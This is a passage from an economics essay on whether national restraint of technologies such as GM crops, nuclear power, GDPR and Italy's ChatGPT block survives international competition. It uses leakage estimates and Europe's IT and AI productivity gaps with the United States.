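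Mokyr thinks political fragmentation helped Europe as a whole even when some governments resisted change. He quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1742 that neighbouring independent states improve by imitating one another, and that small territories limit the power of their rulers. People could also leave, and when Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France, Huguenot craftsmen took their skills to England, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Germany.

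Cardwell's Law is the observation that no country stays technologically creative for long, but that another has usually taken over. Mokyr argues that countries lose their creativity because people whose skills and equipment are tied to the old technology eventually capture the government and slow innovation. The law supports pessimism about restraint, because technology advances somewhere whatever any one country does. But Mokyr's explanation also implies that opponents of new technology have often won in their own countries, even in the leading ones.

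Losing business to competitors doesn't always make workers stop resisting machines. In the 1920s and 1930s Bombay's unions fought changes in the cotton mills, and the city lost much of its market share to other areas. Yet workers still blocked larger spindles there and in two other Indian cotton cities. Mokyr regards open trade as the best protection against such blocking, but he notes that Britain before the 1840s and the United States in the late nineteenth century adopted new technology eagerly while protected by high tariffs.

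### Restraint that survived competition

Workers defending their livelihoods are only one source of resistance. Mokyr's *Technological Inertia in Economic History* also mentions intellectuals who oppose a technology on principle. Principle or fear of accidents has driven much of the opposition to genetically modified crops, nuclear power and the editing of human embryos. Higher profits can't easily buy off such opponents, which may be one reason these limits have lasted longer than the fate of the guilds' limits would suggest.

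The EU has restricted genetically modified crops since the 1990s, although its main agricultural competitors grow them widely. Only one, an insect-resistant maize, is grown commercially in the EU, mostly in Spain. In a 2014 review of studies worldwide, Klümper and Qaim found that the crops raised yields by 22% on average. Europe's farmers have probably given up less than that, because the gains were largest in poorer countries. Some activity did move abroad. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012, and European farmers feed their animals imported soya, most of it genetically modified. But some African governments also rejected the crops, partly to protect their exports to Europe. The crops gave competitors cheaper maize and soya but did not let them impose terms on Europe, which still exports more food by value than it imports.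 Even so, competition is now weakening the policy. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the rules, partly to make European farming more competitive.

Germany's nuclear phase-out was considerably more expensive. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that closing reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident cost €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution, because coal plants and imported electricity filled most of the gap. Some power generation therefore moved abroad, but much of it moved to German coal plants rather than foreign reactors. Germany still closed its last three reactors in 2023. France, which gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, gained a cleaner supply but no decisive economic or military advantage over Germany. Other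 phase-outs have been less durable. Belgium repealed its own in 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy supplies a matter of national security.

Countries have given up little so far by limiting the editing of human embryos that will become children, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can instead test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Baylis and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice, some with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The work might still move abroad, since the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an American start-up, had looked at places where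 it might edit embryos legally, including the United Arab Emirates. No rival has gained an advantage, and any national benefit would take at least a generation to appear. This case is weak evidence about whether one country can hold back alone, because nearly all countries are holding back.

### Which cases history remembers

Both sets of examples are biased samples. Historians know a great deal about the gig mill because it eventually came into use and led to lawsuits and riots. If a guild discouraged an inventor before he built anything, there may be no record of its success. People cite the modern cases because the restraint lasted, which biases that sample in the opposite direction. Limits on technologies that made rivals much richer or stronger may have collapsed quickly or never been adopted.

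Mokyr's example of Tokugawa Japan may be another case in which rivalry defeated resistance to a technology. Its government suppressed muskets to keep a monopoly on violence, and the policy worked while the country was largely closed to foreigners. American warships arrived in 1853, and within 15 years the regime had fallen to opponents with modern rifles.

Restraint can be the reason a technology offers rivals little, so it is hard to tell whether restraint lasts because the technology had little to offer. Engineers who build few reactors have fewer chances to make them cheaper, and nobody knows what European plant breeders would have developed under looser rules. A fairer test would start with all the limits in force at some date, such as 1700 or 1970, estimate how promising each technology seemed at the time, and count how many limits survived.

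## How much activity moves when one jurisdiction tightens its rules

Recent rules allow a better test than the histories of guilds and muskets do, because researchers can compare a place under a new rule with similar places outside it, before and after the rule took effect. Most of these comparisons measure how much an activity fell at home, but far fewer show whether it rose elsewhere, which researchers need to know to calculate a leakage rate.

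Activity that disappears is easy to confuse with activity that moves. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 start-up investments a month, and then Europe passes a strict law. If 18 European deals disappear, Europe has 82 and the United States has 100, so Europe is 18% behind. If ten deals move to the United States instead, the totals are 90 and 110, and Europe is again about 18% behind. The leakage rate, which is the share of lost deals that reappear elsewhere, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but a study that only compared the two totals would report the same 18% gap.

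### Europe's privacy law

Economists have studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, more than any other digital rule. It restricts what firms may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue. It covers any firm that offers goods or services to people in the EU, wherever the firm is based, so a developer that moves to California must still comply if it keeps its European customers.

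*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) estimated that weekly venture deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States after GDPR took effect. Their published study, which covers a longer period, estimated that monthly deals fell by 26.1%, and by about 31% for ventures that rely heavily on data, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six.

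If a deal moved from Europe to the United States, both figures could count it twice, once as a European loss and once as an American gain. But the published study also compared Europe with the rest of the world excluding the United States, and found similar results. If most of the missing deals had gone to the United States, this comparison should have shown a noticeably smaller fall (10% instead of 18% in the example above). So a good part of the missing investment probably wasn't made anywhere, or at least didn't move to the United States.

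Separating investors by where they are based gives better evidence of movement. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21% relative to deals in American ventures. Deals led by EU investors fell by about 13%, which was not statistically significant. American investors acting without European partners did more deals at home. However, the probability that a European deal included investors from both sides rose by about 37%, mainly because Americans joined rounds that a European investor led.

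Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in a revised version of the same paper, also compare European industries that depend heavily on data with those that don't. Funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% in the data-dependent industries, relative to the others. This comparison removes the effects of anything that affected all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy. Researchers still can't use it to trace specific money from Europe to the United States, and American investors might have done more deals at home anyway.

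*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47%. The apps that disappeared had few users, with a combined market share of about 3%. The drop in new apps mattered more, because nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%.

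Apps that left the store for German users also left the stores for countries outside the EU, which suggests that developers had not simply moved their business out of Europe. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% in six other countries, including India, Japan and Israel. If the GDPR was the cause, its leakage rate for apps was below zero, because it reduced activity outside Europe too.

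The same figures are also the study's main weakness, because without an unaffected region for comparison, a worldwide clean-up by Google would look much like a worldwide effect of European law. Janßen and colleagues reply that Google's own campaigns against intrusive apps came well before or well after the spike. They also found that 30% of apps that asked for sensitive permissions left within a quarter, compared with 16% of those that asked for none. Entry also fell on Apple's store. This evidence makes the GDPR the most likely cause, though the size of its effect is less certain.

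Firms outside the technology industry responded by storing less data. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used the records of a large cloud-computing company and found that EU firms cut their stored data by 26% and their computing by 15% relative to similar American firms. Firms that used only one cloud provider showed similar falls, so customers weren't just switching to a competitor. But the study leaves out firms with data centres on both continents, the firms that could most easily have moved their data abroad.

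Demirer and colleagues also suggest why few firms would relocate. The law made data about 22% more expensive to use, but data is such a small part of most firms' costs that total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. A firm would be unlikely to leave its staff and customers for so small a saving. An investor who has not yet invested in a European start-up gives up much less by choosing an American one.

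### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, citing privacy concerns, and lifted the block late that month after OpenAI, the developer, responded to the concerns. The block is a test of the second route, remote supply, because ChatGPT came from abroad and programmers could still try to reach it.

The best-known result comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by about 50% in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced this result. The paper measured output by software releases on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and releases are rare. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures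 of their activity showed no significant change.

In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same economists compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain and found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them wrong answers they couldn't spot.

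Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Beyond Code*, which followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and estimates that losing ChatGPT reduced coding output by 6.4%. The earlier study covered only four working days after the block, which may be too short to show the effect on a software project. But a longer window leaves more time for something else to affect Italian programmers. A modest loss seems more likely than no loss or a collapse.

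Some Italians looked for a way round the block. On the first working day, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a computer appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale of relative search interest. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week. Neither figure measures how many people got back into ChatGPT. People who searched for a VPN may not have used one, and many employers forbid them. The block also didn't cover GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, so programmers could legally use that instead. Bonabi and colleagues conclude from their checks that VPNs and other AI models are unlikely to have changed their results much.

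Italy's block had some effect, but users got around it through foreign access and domestic substitutes. It also gave Italy bargaining power, and OpenAI made changes within a month to get its Italian users back. The small loss of programming output doesn't reflect this effect.

A similar block today would reduce output by far more than 6.4%, and businesses would press harder for repeal. In 2023 a programmer typically pasted a question into a chatbot and copied the answer back, but companies now give AI agents whole tasks and access to their files and accounts. A block on websites would also be much weaker, because Italian computers would already hold copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But a bank or hospital can't run its daily work through an illicit VPN as easily as a student can. A rule that held employers responsible for how they use AI, whichever model they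 ran, could probably bind large organisations even if individuals ignored it.

### Data centres

Gradient Flow, a newsletter on AI, warns that when a town or state blocks a data centre, the project may just move to Texas or Tennessee, or to another country, possibly one with less democratic oversight. The newsletter doesn't measure how often this happens.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when data centres used about 7% of its electricity. It began accepting applications again in 2022, but in small amounts and with strict efficiency requirements. The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, had about 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2021. By 2024 it had more than 1,000, counting sites still planned or under construction, compared with the roughly 1,400 that Singapore has.

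Johor was close enough to serve Singapore's customers with almost no delay, and its land and power were cheaper. Some of its growth was surely displaced from Singapore. But much of it came after 2022, when the AI boom had increased demand for computing almost everywhere and Chinese companies were looking for sites abroad. The leakage rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how much Singapore would have built without its moratorium. Singapore did save its own land and electricity. Johor later became more selective too, rejecting close to a third of applications in 2024, partly to protect its water supply.

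Dublin is a less clear case. From about 2022, Ireland's grid operator effectively refused new connections for data centres around the city. Even so, data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because existing sites and those with earlier contracts kept expanding. Some developers planned their own gas-fired power plants. The limit seems to have slowed growth without moving existing data centres, but there is little systematic evidence on where the refused projects went.

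American towns and counties have passed many moratoria since 2025, and legislators in several states have proposed statewide ones. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones by early 2025. Those totals don't show what became of the projects, and individual cases differ a good deal:

- In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the land for a large data centre. The developer kept the same site, outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water.
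- In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. A few months later the neighbouring village of Mount Pleasant, where it was already building, approved a large expansion.
- A small township voted 4 to 1 against rezoning land for a data centre, but the developer sued, and the township settled because it couldn't afford to keep fighting. Gradient Flow cites this as a case of a rich company overriding a democratic decision.

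Only Mount Pleasant looks like ordinary leakage, and Microsoft might have expanded there anyway. The village has a strong reason to welcome what its neighbour refuses, since Gradient Flow reports that it expected about $19.6 million in property tax from Microsoft in 2026, or about $700 for each of its 28,000 residents. But such leakage depends on willing neighbours, and they are becoming scarcer. Two years ago developers asked towns for subsidies, but some officials now think they can refuse subsidies and demand larger payments from developers. As more places refuse projects, each refusal should move less activity and prevent or reshape more of it, even if the towns never coordinate.

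### AI products that reach Europe late

A company can also respond to a strict rule by keeping a product out of the market. Several well-known AI products reached the EU months after their first release:

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
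| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

Google and Meta held back products after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions, while Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Companies have an interest in blaming regulation, and they often release products in stages for other reasons, such as language. These examples are also biased towards products famous enough for their absence to make the news, and they leave out products that were never released. In a survey of German app developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in eleven had decided because of the GDPR not to launch an app they had already built.

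All five delays ended, although Meta's assistant first arrived in Europe without some of its American features. The EU has some 450 million people, many of them rich by world standards, and few large companies want to give up that market for good. A small country with equally strict rules might wait much longer. Leakage to other countries was probably low, because keeping an assistant from Europeans for a year gives Americans no reason to use theirs more. Some business may have gone to rival products already on sale in Europe, but it would have stayed in the European market.

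### Pollution havens

Economists have looked for the same patterns in heavy industry for decades. Most studies reject the pollution haven hypothesis, which holds that differences in environmental rules largely determine where dirty industries locate. There is more evidence that stricter rules push some production elsewhere, but that wages, transport, skills and access to customers usually matter more. A 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that environmental rules can have small harmful effects on trade, employment and plant location in the short run, mostly in polluting and energy-intensive industries.

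American air-quality law shows both the effect and the difficulty of measuring it. Greenstone (2002) compared counties that faced stricter rules because they failed federal air standards with counties that met the standards. Over 15 years, the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. As with the venture deals, that number counts a job twice if it moved from a strict county to a lenient one. Hanna (2010) found that the same law led the American multinationals it affected to increase their foreign output by about 9%. That shift is real but limited, since the 9% is relative to what they already produced overseas.

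Levinson and Taylor (2008) looked at lost market share and found that American industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. For the average industry, rising costs explained about a tenth of the growth in trade.

The average effect of tighter rules can be small even when the effect is large in industries that are easy to move. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) found that pollution rules had a much stronger effect on imports in "footloose" industries, those with low transport costs and little invested in buildings and equipment. Many of the dirtiest industries, such as cement, are expensive to move, which helps explain why the overall effect is small. Software costs less to transport than cement, so the small average effect in heavy industry may not apply to AI.

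### What predicts high leakage

None of these cases gives a reliable estimate of what share of activity moves, but together they suggest which activities do. The ratings in the last column are rough judgements.

| Restraint | Can the activity move? | Can outsiders supply it remotely? | Is there a substitute nearby? | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, American investors | Yes, for new deals | Not relevant | Yes, start-ups at home | Moderate |
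| GDPR, apps | Yes, but the rule follows the user | Not lawfully, without complying | Few | Zero or below |
| Italian block on ChatGPT | Users stay put | Yes, through a VPN | Yes, other AI tools | Moderate to high |
| Singapore's moratorium | Yes, for new sites | Yes | Yes, Johor | High |
| AI products withheld from the EU | Users stay put | Partly | Yes, rival products | Low |

Whether a company moves its activity depends heavily on whether it has already invested in a place. Existing data centres in Dublin stayed and grew, but a company choosing its next site can pick another city at almost no cost. A new rule may therefore seem harmless for several years while new investment gradually goes elsewhere. Studies that end a year or two after a rule takes effect, as most of those on the GDPR do, would miss much of this shift.

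Remote supply matters more for AI than for most industries, but how much it matters depends on what the rule covers. If a rule only limits where computers can be located, people can still buy the same computing from abroad. A rule based on where the user is, like the GDPR or New York's school moratorium, also binds foreign suppliers, provided the authorities can find and penalize the user or the supplier. Italy could pressure OpenAI because the company wanted Italian customers, but it would have much less power over someone anonymously running a downloaded model.

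Rules are easier to avoid when there is a substitute nearby. Singapore had Johor next door, but a country far from any willing neighbour might lose less activity, at least in services where a delay of a few hundredths of a second matters. Distance matters much less for training a model, so a moratorium on training in one country would probably send much of that work abroad. A rule that a person must decide whether to expel a pupil would move almost no activity.

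## What slower technology adoption cost Europe after 1995

Western Europe's experience with information technology (IT) is the best-measured case of what countries lose by using a technology less than their rivals do for decades. Short studies of rules like the GDPR can't show such long-term losses. From the mid-1990s, American firms invested more in computers and software than European firms did, and gained more from them.

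After decades of catching up with the United States in productivity, Europe began to fall behind after 1995. *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (2008), by the economists Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer, compares growth in output per hour worked. In the United States, growth rose from about 1.2% a year between 1973 and 1995 to 2.3% a year between 1995 and 2006. In the 15 countries that made up the EU before 2004, it fell from 2.4% to 1.5% a year.

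A difference of 0.8 percentage points a year adds up slowly. Over 11 years, American output per hour gained about 9% on Europe's ((1.023 ÷ 1.015)¹¹ ≈ 1.09). At that pace, it would take 88 years to double relative to Europe's.

### Where the gap opened

Economists use growth accounting to split growth in output per hour into parts:

growth in output per hour = contribution of workers' skills + contribution of IT capital per hour + contribution of other capital per hour + multifactor productivity growth

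Each type of capital counts in proportion to the share of income it earns. If computers and software earn 5% of all income, and the amount of them per hour worked grows by 20% in a year, they contribute 1 percentage point to labour productivity growth. Multifactor productivity growth is what remains after subtracting the other contributions. It includes better organisation and new ideas, but also any errors in measuring the rest.

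Van Ark and colleagues found that heavier investment in IT accounted for some of America's growth lead over Europe, but that faster growth in multifactor productivity accounted for most of it.

*Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) summarises evidence that Europe's productivity growth fell behind that of the United States in industries that use a lot of IT, mainly services such as retail, wholesale, finance and business services. In industries that make computers and chips, productivity growth sped up about as much in Europe as in the United States. A supermarket chain can link its tills to its warehouses so that each sale triggers a new order, but it gains little unless it also reorganises its deliveries and staff. Bloom and colleagues left finance out of their own study because the 2008 financial crisis suggested that some of the gains in that industry had never been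 real.

### American firms under European law

IT cost about the same on both sides of the Atlantic. Perhaps something about the United States, such as lighter regulation or a bigger market, helped firms use it, or perhaps American firms managed their people differently. Bloom and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by studying American-owned businesses in Europe, which faced the same laws as other businesses there.

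The main data in "Americans Do IT Better" cover more than 11,000 British workplaces from 1995 to 2003. In the industries that used IT most, 10% more IT capital per worker was associated with about 0.5% more output per worker if the owner was an American multinational, but only about 0.1% more if the owner was British or from another country. Workplaces also got more from their IT after an American company took them over, but not after a non-American multinational did.

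The most likely reason for the American advantage in using IT is how American firms hire, promote, reward and dismiss people. Bloom and colleagues interviewed managers about these practices and matched the answers to data on 720 firms in seven European countries. American subsidiaries scored higher than other firms. Once the scores were taken into account, the American advantage fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

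Their estimate of the effect is simple to reproduce. For each 1% increase in IT per worker, American-owned workplaces gained about 0.037% more output than others. IT per hour was growing by 22% a year, so the difference was about 0.8 percentage points a year. These industries employ about half of all workers, so the effect on the whole economy is about 0.4 points, or half of the transatlantic gap. This assumes that American firms have the same advantage at home as their subsidiaries have in Britain, but companies that expand abroad are probably better than average.

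American subsidiaries did well under European law, so the law can't have been an absolute barrier to using IT. It may still have shaped how European firms were run. Bloom and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 across countries between flexible employment rules and high scores for managing people. German firms, however, scored well despite strict rules. Britain is also a fairly easy test of whether firms can use IT well under European law, because it regulates dismissal lightly by European standards.

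### Why Germany lost less ground than Italy

European countries differed so much that no single explanation is likely to fit them all. Schivardi and Schmitz (2020), in *The IT revolution and Southern Europe's two lost decades*, give these figures:

| | Productivity growth per year, 1995–2015 | IT capital in 2014 as a multiple of its 1995 level |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.4% | 4.6 |
| Germany | 1.1% | 4.0 |
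| Portugal | 0.5% | 2.6 |
| Spain | 0.1% | 3.7 |
| Italy | 0.1% | 1.5 |

(Their measure of productivity leaves out growth that comes from buildings, vehicles and other non-IT capital.)

Over those 20 years the United States gained about 6% on Germany and 29% on Italy. Germany, the varieties-of-capitalism school's favourite example of a coordinated economy, lost the least ground of the four European countries, even though it kept its works councils and much of its industry-wide bargaining. Spain bought almost as much new IT as Germany and gained very little from it.

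Schivardi and Schmitz mainly blame southern European management. Countries with better-managed firms grew faster than others after 1995 but not before, which suggests that IT made good management more valuable. To estimate the effect, they built a model in which southern economies differ from northern ones only in having less effective managers. When IT arrives, southern firms gain less from it, fewer of them adopt it, and some skilled workers emigrate. The model accounts for 35% of Italy's divergence from Germany between 1995 and 2008, 47% of Spain's and 81% of Portugal's.

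In the model, subsidies for IT make the divergence slightly worse, because low adoption is a result of weak management. Schivardi and Schmitz advise caution about this finding, since they left out market failures that might justify a subsidy. They also accept that other causes contributed, such as the cheap capital that flowed to unproductive firms after the euro was created.

Southern Europe grew quickly before 1995 even though its institutions already had many faults. Rules and habits that do little harm with one technology can apparently do much more with the next. A country that restrains AI today therefore can't judge how much harm its rules will do in the future by how much they have done so far.

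### Rules that slowed adoption

Employment protection is the most plausible link between democratic restraint and slow adoption. A new computer system may fail, and a firm that can't easily dismiss staff loses more if it does. Bartelsman, Gautier and de Wind (2016), in *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation*, found that risky, innovative industries were smaller in countries with strict protection. In their model, this effect explains a considerable part of Europe's slowdown relative to the United States.

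In 1996 the British government tightened planning rules to make it harder to open large stores outside town centres. Haskel and Sadun (2012), in *Regulation and UK Retailing Productivity*, found that supermarket chains turned to smaller shops, which lowered productivity growth in retail by about 0.4 percentage points a year, or around 40% of the industry's slowdown. Elected politicians chose this restraint to protect town centres, not to slow the spread of computers.

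Market fragmentation is harder to count as restraint. An American software company can sell to some 340 million people in one language and under broadly similar rules, while a European rival faces 24 official languages and 27 systems of tax and insolvency law. This is closer to a failure of coordination between states, because voters never chose these differences as a limit on technology and removing them would take more common European law.

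Measurement problems explain less of the gap. Statistical offices adjust differently for improvements in computers, but Bloom and colleagues note that the gap remains when researchers apply the same adjustments to both sides. Some of Europe's slowdown also came from reforms that brought less skilled people into work, which lowers average output per hour even if everyone is better off.

None of these studies isolates the share of the gap that came from democratic restraint. That share could be substantial if the term covers any rule that voters supported, including employment protection and planning law, but it is probably close to zero if the term covers only decisions to slow a technology down. No European electorate voted to keep computers out of shops and offices, and the GDPR and the AI Act came more than 20 years after the gap opened. If half of the gap came from rules voters chose,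 an assumption that favors critics of regulation, those rules would have lowered output per hour by 4% or 5% after 11 years.

### What Europeans paid and what they kept

The gap has widened since 2006. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, examined it in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a European Commission report usually called the Draghi report. Its main figure, according to PYMNTS's *Draghi Report Says EU Faces 'Existential' Competitive Challenge for Tech Investment*, is that EU labour productivity fell from 95% of the American level in 1995 to below 80%. The United States therefore gained at least 19% on the EU in a little under three decades.

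Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report a much larger divergence in *Mind the Gap*. They write that output per hour rose by 88% in the United States and 30% in the euro area between 1995 and 2025, which would be a relative US gain of 45%. Their comparison covers a different group of countries from Draghi's, and it probably also sets American businesses against whole European economies, including public services, where measured productivity rises slowly. Draghi's figure is therefore the safer guide to how far Europe as a whole has fallen behind.

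*Draghi's Report* (2024) states that real disposable income per head has grown almost twice as much in the United States as in the EU since 2000. But a typical American household gained less than this average suggests, because American incomes have become much more unequal. According to the *World Inequality Report 2018*, the richest 1% received about a tenth of all income in both the United States and Western Europe in 1980. By 2016 their share was 20% in the United States and 12% in Western Europe.

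Europeans also have more free time. The average German worker puts in about 1,350 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an American. Shorter hours explain part of the difference in income per person, but they can't explain a gap in output per hour.

Europe did not gain its leisure and equality by adopting IT slowly. Denmark and Sweden have strong unions, long holidays and fairly equal incomes, and they are among the heaviest users of digital technology in Europe. Italy adopted IT slowly and gained little from doing so.

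Europeans kept their ability to govern themselves even though American productivity grew faster. No EU country lost its democracy as a result, and the EU went on to impose strict rules on America's richest companies. But the country that pulled ahead was an ally that helped defend most of Europe, and a hostile state might have used the same lead against Europeans.

Dependence on foreign suppliers has been a less visible cost. The Draghi report says three American companies hold more than 65% of the European cloud market. In 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself. Buying more American software sooner would have deepened this dependence, because Europe lacked large suppliers of its own.

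That shortage may also explain most of the more recent productivity gap. ITIF (2024), an American technology think tank, quotes the Draghi report's claim that, excluding the tech sector, EU productivity growth over the past 20 years would be broadly level with America's. Before 2006 Europe had fallen behind mainly in using technology, but later it seems to have fallen behind mainly in producing it. Limits on how a school or a bus company uses a technology have little to do with that lag in production.

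The Draghi report blames regulation for part of the shortage, counting about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Such rules could well make it harder for a start-up to grow. But many of them are recent, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft were dominant in Europe before most of the laws were passed.

### The AI gap in 2025 and 2026

Europe is also adopting AI more slowly than the United States. Bick and colleagues surveyed about 21,000 workers in the United States and six European countries in January and February 2026 and used official surveys of firms.

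| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job, early 2026 | 43% | 32% (six countries) |
| Firms that use AI to produce goods or services, early 2025 | 7% | 4% (EU) |
| Share of all working hours that AI saves | 2.3% | 1.4% (six countries) |

American workers used AI for 5.2% of their working hours, roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. The gap is growing. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the proportion of workers using AI rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States, but by no more than 1.1 points in Germany, France or Italy.

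Differences within Europe are even larger. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI, compared with 5.2% of Romanian firms, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The GDPR and the AI Act apply in both countries, so EU law can't be the reason for this eightfold difference, although it might lower AI use across the EU.

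The transatlantic gap in AI use seems to have much the same causes as the gap in IT. AI products cost about the same in Europe and the United States. Bick and colleagues found that differences in education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size account for 55% of the gap between American workers and those in the six European countries. Adding differences in whether employers encourage staff to use AI accounts for nearly all of it. Among workers who had received neither AI tools nor training, 47% of those whose employer encouraged them to use AI did so, compared with 10% of the rest.

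Encouragement may partly result from adoption, because managers probably promote AI where their staff already find it useful. Unions and works councils might also affect how much employers encourage AI use, which the study doesn't test. Still, if management is the main obstacle, looser rules will achieve less than their supporters hope. The EU has delayed some of its AI Act partly to help its firms compete, but a delay won't help a firm whose managers have no plan for using AI.

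Europe seems to have lost little so far by adopting AI more slowly. The difference between the United States and Europe in time saved by AI is 0.9% of working hours, about as much as Europe lost to the United States in a single year after 1995. Bick and colleagues put the American advantage at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of labour productivity, depending on the European country.

Their industry data suggest a larger effect. In the United States, industries where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher had about 3.7 percentage points more productivity growth from 2019 to 2025, relative to their earlier trends. AI is unlikely to have caused all of that. If ten more workers in every hundred use AI and each saves 6% of their hours, as American users report, the industry saves only 0.6% of its hours. Fast-growing industries may have been quicker to adopt AI, and Bick and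 colleagues don't claim that the link is causal. But the savings workers report leave out any work that AI does without them, which matters more as companies hand whole tasks to AI agents.

### Whether delay will cost more with AI

The cost of delay depends on how much growth AI adds and on whether the late country eventually catches up in using it. Suppose a country follows the leader's path exactly, but *d* years later. If AI adds growth of *g* a year, then

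leader's output per hour ÷ follower's output per hour = (1 + *g*)ᵈ

A three-year delay puts the leader 3% ahead if AI adds 1% a year, and 33% ahead if it adds 10%. In both cases the gap then stays the same size. Europe's experience with IT was worse, because the gap kept growing for decades. European firms could buy the same computers as American firms, but many never learned to use them as well.

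Bloom and colleagues warned in 2012 that another wave of rapid technological change might favour American firms for the same reasons as the last one. Delaying AI could also do more harm than delaying IT did. If AI speeds up its own development, *g* would rise over time and the gap would widen even if the delay stayed at three years. Dependence on foreign suppliers would become more serious too, because a ministry can replace a foreign word processor fairly easily but would struggle to replace a foreign AI system that had taken over its officials' work.

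Other features of AI could make delay less harmful. An employee can start using a chatbot in a web browser without waiting for the company to rebuild its warehouses. Late adopters can buy better and cheaper systems than early adopters had, and copy the uses that worked.

Late adopters may also avoid some of the pioneers' mistakes. In one experiment that Bick and colleagues describe, management consultants produced worse work when they used GPT-4, a 2023 model, for tasks designed to be beyond its abilities. In another, researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. Revenue rose by 15% among those who had already been doing well and fell by 10% among those who had been doing badly. Both groups received similar advice, but the weaker entrepreneurs followed the wrong parts. A year's delay could save such businesses money if they used the year to learn to tell good advice from bad.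 But many firms in southern Europe didn't learn to use computers well even over two decades.

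## Which uses of AI face foreign competition and which do not

Europe's productivity gap with the United States is an average over car factories, banks, primary schools and everything else. A car factory that falls behind in technology loses orders to foreign ones, while a primary school in the same position keeps its pupils. So instead of asking whether competition defeats restraint, it makes more sense to ask where it does. Three tests help to sort the uses of AI:

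1. **Customers:** does a foreign rival that delegates work to AI take customers from those who refrain?
2. **Security:** does the rival's delegation make a country that refrains easier to attack or coerce?
3. **Remote supply:** can somebody abroad provide the service to people at home?

A use of AI is exposed if a foreign rival's delegation to AI directly harms those who refrain, either by taking their customers or by weakening their security. Otherwise it is sheltered. Foreign suppliers' ability to provide a service remotely doesn't in itself harm those who refrain, but it helps people get around a rule, and a sheltered use can become exposed once those suppliers start to win the business.

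### How economists measure tradability

In the 2000s, when many Americans feared that office jobs would move to India, economists studied which services could be supplied remotely. *Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs* (Jensen and Kletzer, 2010) starts from the observation that every town has primary schools, whereas film production is concentrated in Los Angeles, which sells films to everyone else. If Americans trade a service between cities, they may also be able to trade it between countries.

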